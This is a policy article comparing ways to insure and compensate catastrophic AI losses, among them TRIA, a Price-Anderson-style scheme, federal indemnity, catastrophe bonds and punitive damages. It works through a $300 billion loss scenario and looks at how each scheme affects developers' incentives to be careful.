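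Trout and colleagues later combined these ideas in a single scheme that layers private insurance, an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds and shared liability among developers, with the government covering the top layer. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, modeled on the one for nuclear power, but to phase it in.

Gabriel Weil, a law scholar at the University of Houston, would rely on the courts instead. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the plan, recommends strict liability, compulsory insurance and wider use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that could have become a $300 billion disaster. If a jury thought one in 100 such incidents would end in disaster, it could add $3 billion to the award, the expected loss from the risk the developer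 took.

| Proposal | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Where the state's liability ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, for comparison | Reactor owners, mostly after an accident | Nuclear accident that harms the public | Insurers for the first layer, the law for the second | It owes nothing unless Congress votes the money |
| Federal indemnity | Developers, for each training run | A disaster of a kind the program covers | The government, using an expert survey | No stated limit |
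| Compulsory catastrophe cover | Developers, through premiums | Named catastrophes | A mutual or a forced pool | Outside the plan |
| Cyber backstop | Commercial policyholders, after a payout | Total insured cyber losses | Nobody in advance | At a fixed cap |
| Punitive damages | Developers, through court awards | A judgment after a smaller accident | Judges and juries | It pays nothing |

### Defining the event

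TRIA's purpose test would exclude most AI accidents. A nuclear accident is easier to define than an AI accident because instruments can measure a radiation release and trace it to a reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but says the sources of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

Trout's definition of a Critical AI Occurrence could combine a minimum loss with particular technical failures, kinds of weapon or types of damaged infrastructure, and each of these criteria is open to dispute. Insurers don't yet agree on how to define AI. Bloomberg Law compares two policy forms, one referring to systems with "human-defined objectives" and the other to systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

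Establishing the cause is harder still. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the program that exploits it, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was used. Officials would also have to decide how many events occurred. The Fukushima calculation triples the shared layer because there were three reactors. If one faulty model caused losses at 10,000 companies, the victims' lawyers would want to count many accidents, while the developer would want to count one.

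FDD's trigger is total insured losses across the industry, so the Treasury could decide whether to pay without establishing the cause. A scheme that charged developers afterwards would still need an investigation to determine which developer to bill. That investigation could run for years without delaying victims' payments, which is an advantage over certification.

### Running a $300 billion loss through both models

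A $100 billion cap would have comfortably covered September 11, but AI losses might be far larger. Many experts fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic, and Trout and colleagues put the health-related cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. Trout estimated in the 2025 article that even companies with several large policies have no more than $20 billion of private cover.

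Suppose a faulty or sabotaged model causes $300 billion of losses across the American economy. The assumptions most favorable to TRIA are that Congress has dropped the certification requirement, every loss is insured in an eligible line, and each insurer's losses are proportional to its premiums. The insurers' deductibles would then total $65.4 billion, and the government and insurers would share losses between that amount and the cap in TRIA's usual proportions.

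The table compares this with Price-Anderson at its current amounts. The last column shows a hypothetical AI version in which the developer at fault carries $2 billion of insurance, and five developers, including that one, then pay up to $20 billion each.

| Billions of dollars | TRIA | Price-Anderson | AI version of Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 72.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reactor owners or AI developers, afterwards | 0 | 15.8 | 100 |
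| Treasury | 27.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpaid unless Congress acts | 200 | 283.7 | 198 |

Under TRIA, a business with a $3 million claim would receive $1 million. Under Price-Anderson, it would receive about $163,000, some of it years later. Once payments passed 15 percent of the available money, a federal court would have to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

TRIA and Price-Anderson also leave different people unpaid. TRIA helps only those who bought insurance, so an uninsured household gets nothing from it. Price-Anderson pays anyone with a valid claim against the reactor's owner. An AI version of Price-Anderson would let that household claim from the developer's insurance and then from the shared fund, but the household would have to prove that the AI model caused the harm.

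The assumption that every loss is insured matters greatly. If exclusions left only $60 billion of the $300 billion insured, each insurer would lose about 18 percent of its premium. None would reach its 20 percent deductible, so the Treasury would pay nothing, and victims would bear $240 billion in uninsured losses. A bomb's losses fall heavily on a few insurers, but an AI model shared by thousands of firms could cause every insurer a loss just below its deductible.

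Congress could raise the cap. Without a cap, insurers in the fully insured case would pay $112.3 billion and the Treasury $187.7 billion. Trout argues that raising a liability cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. Trout may be right about incentives, but victims of a larger loss would still go unpaid.

### Finding someone to repay the state

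The dental practice in Nebraska can pay its surcharge after a terrorist attack elsewhere, but a widespread AI failure may harm the practice itself. More than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect at one could hurt a large share of the policyholders who are supposed to repay the government.

At 2025 premiums, the Treasury would need about 19 years to recover its $187.7 billion through discretionary surcharges at their 3 percent limit. The government can borrow for that long, but the surcharges would fall on businesses still recovering from the failure and on others that had never used the model.

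Charging the AI developers would be fairer, but there are few of them to share the loss. Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion from modest yearly payments because it covers 95 reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $60 billion each to cover the whole $300 billion loss.

In mid-2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a sudden $20 billion liability, that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive one by raising more money, and that smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then, and the stock market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported. That is a reason to expect more from the developers now, though shares aren't cash and would lose value after a catastrophe. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent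 of which it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

The developers would probably all be in financial trouble at once. Japan shut down its other reactors after Fukushima, and a government might likewise order similar AI models offline until it understood what had gone wrong. Developers would then owe billions while earning much less. Under the hypothetical AI version, the victims would be short another $20 billion if the developer at fault went bankrupt.

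Collecting money beforehand solves this, but it takes time. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year into a fund, it would take 20 years to reach $100 billion before investment income. Catastrophe bonds provide the full amount as soon as they are sold, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for the extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't handle. But such bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

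### Setting a price without data

Price-Anderson shows that insurers can price a rare disaster. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million limit. Leaving aside other costs, premiums at that rate would cover one total loss every 455 years.

Trout talked to insurers and found that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover would probably cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. By the same arithmetic, that would pay for one total loss every 10 to 17 years. The two prices differ by a factor of roughly 30 to 45, partly because insurers know so little. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere past $500 million, which is why the proposed $2 billion requirement needs a mutual or a forced pool.

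Insurers have sometimes judged such risks better than governments. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while the official estimate was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. But engineers knew how reactors fail, and a reactor runs for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an estimate might be out of date before anyone could check it.

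Trout's indemnity plan uses an expert survey to try to get a price from people who know the models, including the developers. Under the survey's scoring method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted score higher.

Suppose 100 experts are asked whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000. If the group predicted that 20 would choose "above" and 40 do, those 40 earn a bonus. The 60 who chose "below" lose points because the group predicted 80. The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who expects the others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too.

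A developer has a reason to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests leaving its answers out when calculating its fee. But developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' risks, which would raise those rivals' fees. Experts with no stake in the result would have to heavily outnumber the developers.

Honest experts can also be wrong. If they put the chance that a training run leads to a $300 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss is $30 million. At 1 in 1,000, it is $300 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a model nobody has built yet.

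The cyber market is the closest precedent for insuring a fast-changing technology, but researchers disagree about what it shows. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of premiums in 2017, despite the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff point to the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not foreseen and which led them to double or triple many premiums. Trout blames the pandemic for the later losses, but the pandemic can't explain a surge that began in 2019.

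### Keeping developers careful

A business that buys terrorism cover is a possible victim that can put up barriers but can't decide whether anyone attacks. An AI developer decides how to train a model, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Cheap cover for AI developers could therefore weaken the main defence against an AI catastrophe, whereas cheap terrorism cover weakens a fairly minor defence against attacks.

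Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $300 billion loss, and $50 million a year of extra safety work would halve that chance. The work is well worth doing, because it reduces the average loss by $150 million a year. The table shows what the developer itself would save if it has $50 billion to lose.

| Arrangement | Developer's exposure | Average yearly saving from the safety work |
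|---|---|---|
| Liability, no insurance | $50 billion, everything it has | $25 million |
| Free federal cover above $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 million |
| Federal cover with a fee equal to the average loss | The fee itself | $150 million |

The developer would skip the work in the first two cases and do it in the third. Liability alone falls short because a company can't lose more than it has, a point Weil also makes in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Free cover is much worse. A fee based on the risk corrects both problems, but only if whoever sets it notices the safety work and lowers the fee. Trout points out that the fees charged for federal cover under Price-Anderson didn't do this, because they depended on a plant's power output.

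An insurer that can't price each developer's precautions can still use a cruder method and refuse to cover developers that don't take them. In the nuclear industry, insurers inspect each site and adjust its premium. Members of the reactor owners' mutual must also join an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility didn't heed that body's warnings, the body passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

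Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers would manage anything similar, because cyber insurers have struggled to do so for two decades. Companies did not have to report most incidents, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed technical details and set most premiums by revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to spend more on security. Insurers also often lacked good evidence of which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept that information out of incident reports in case it came up in a lawsuit.

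FDD also concedes that insurers' checks have not changed companies' security much, although the admission doesn't help its case for a backstop.

Trout replied to the sceptics in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, agreeing that insurers won't reduce harm without help. The longer article attributes many of insurers' failures in cyber insurance to competition. An insurer that inspects too closely loses customers, and one that pays for research helps its rivals. A single insurer that everyone must use has neither problem, which may be why nuclear inspections work.

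That answers the complaint about questionnaires but does much less about the lack of evidence on safeguards, because a monopoly can't demand the right precautions if nobody knows what they are. Nuclear inspectors could draw on an established branch of engineering, whereas AI insurers would begin with broad ideas about audits and testing.

Compulsory purchase is also justified because the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to race ahead and the least likely to buy cover. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through their own captive insurers, since a captive would have no reason to question its parent company. TRIA doesn't bar captives, and in the Treasury's Newark scenario they received nearly all the federal money.

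The state can also pay victims first and then pursue the developer. TRIA already gives the federal government the right to take over the claims it pays, and although terrorists seldom have any money to recover, AI developers do. In the example, such a right would restore only the $25 million incentive, because the state can't collect more than the developer has. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the law first makes them liable.

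The US Energy Department has another way to combine public cover with penalties for the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. The government indemnifies them completely, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for deliberate violations. A government can impose penalties like these without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, as long as its rules are clear enough to tell when someone has broken them.

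Weil's punitive damages would put pressure on developers before a catastrophe, without a fund or an official price. Trout objects that juries would be guessing at probabilities and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that the method needs near misses. Without a near miss, no case would reach a court before the catastrophe.

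Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with compulsory reporting, as California did in a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. That law caps fines at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, so it does little to deter anyone. But the reports would still be useful, because risk-based fees and safety conditions both require data on incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. Congress could require the reports now and set the fee later, once it has learned from them which precautions work.
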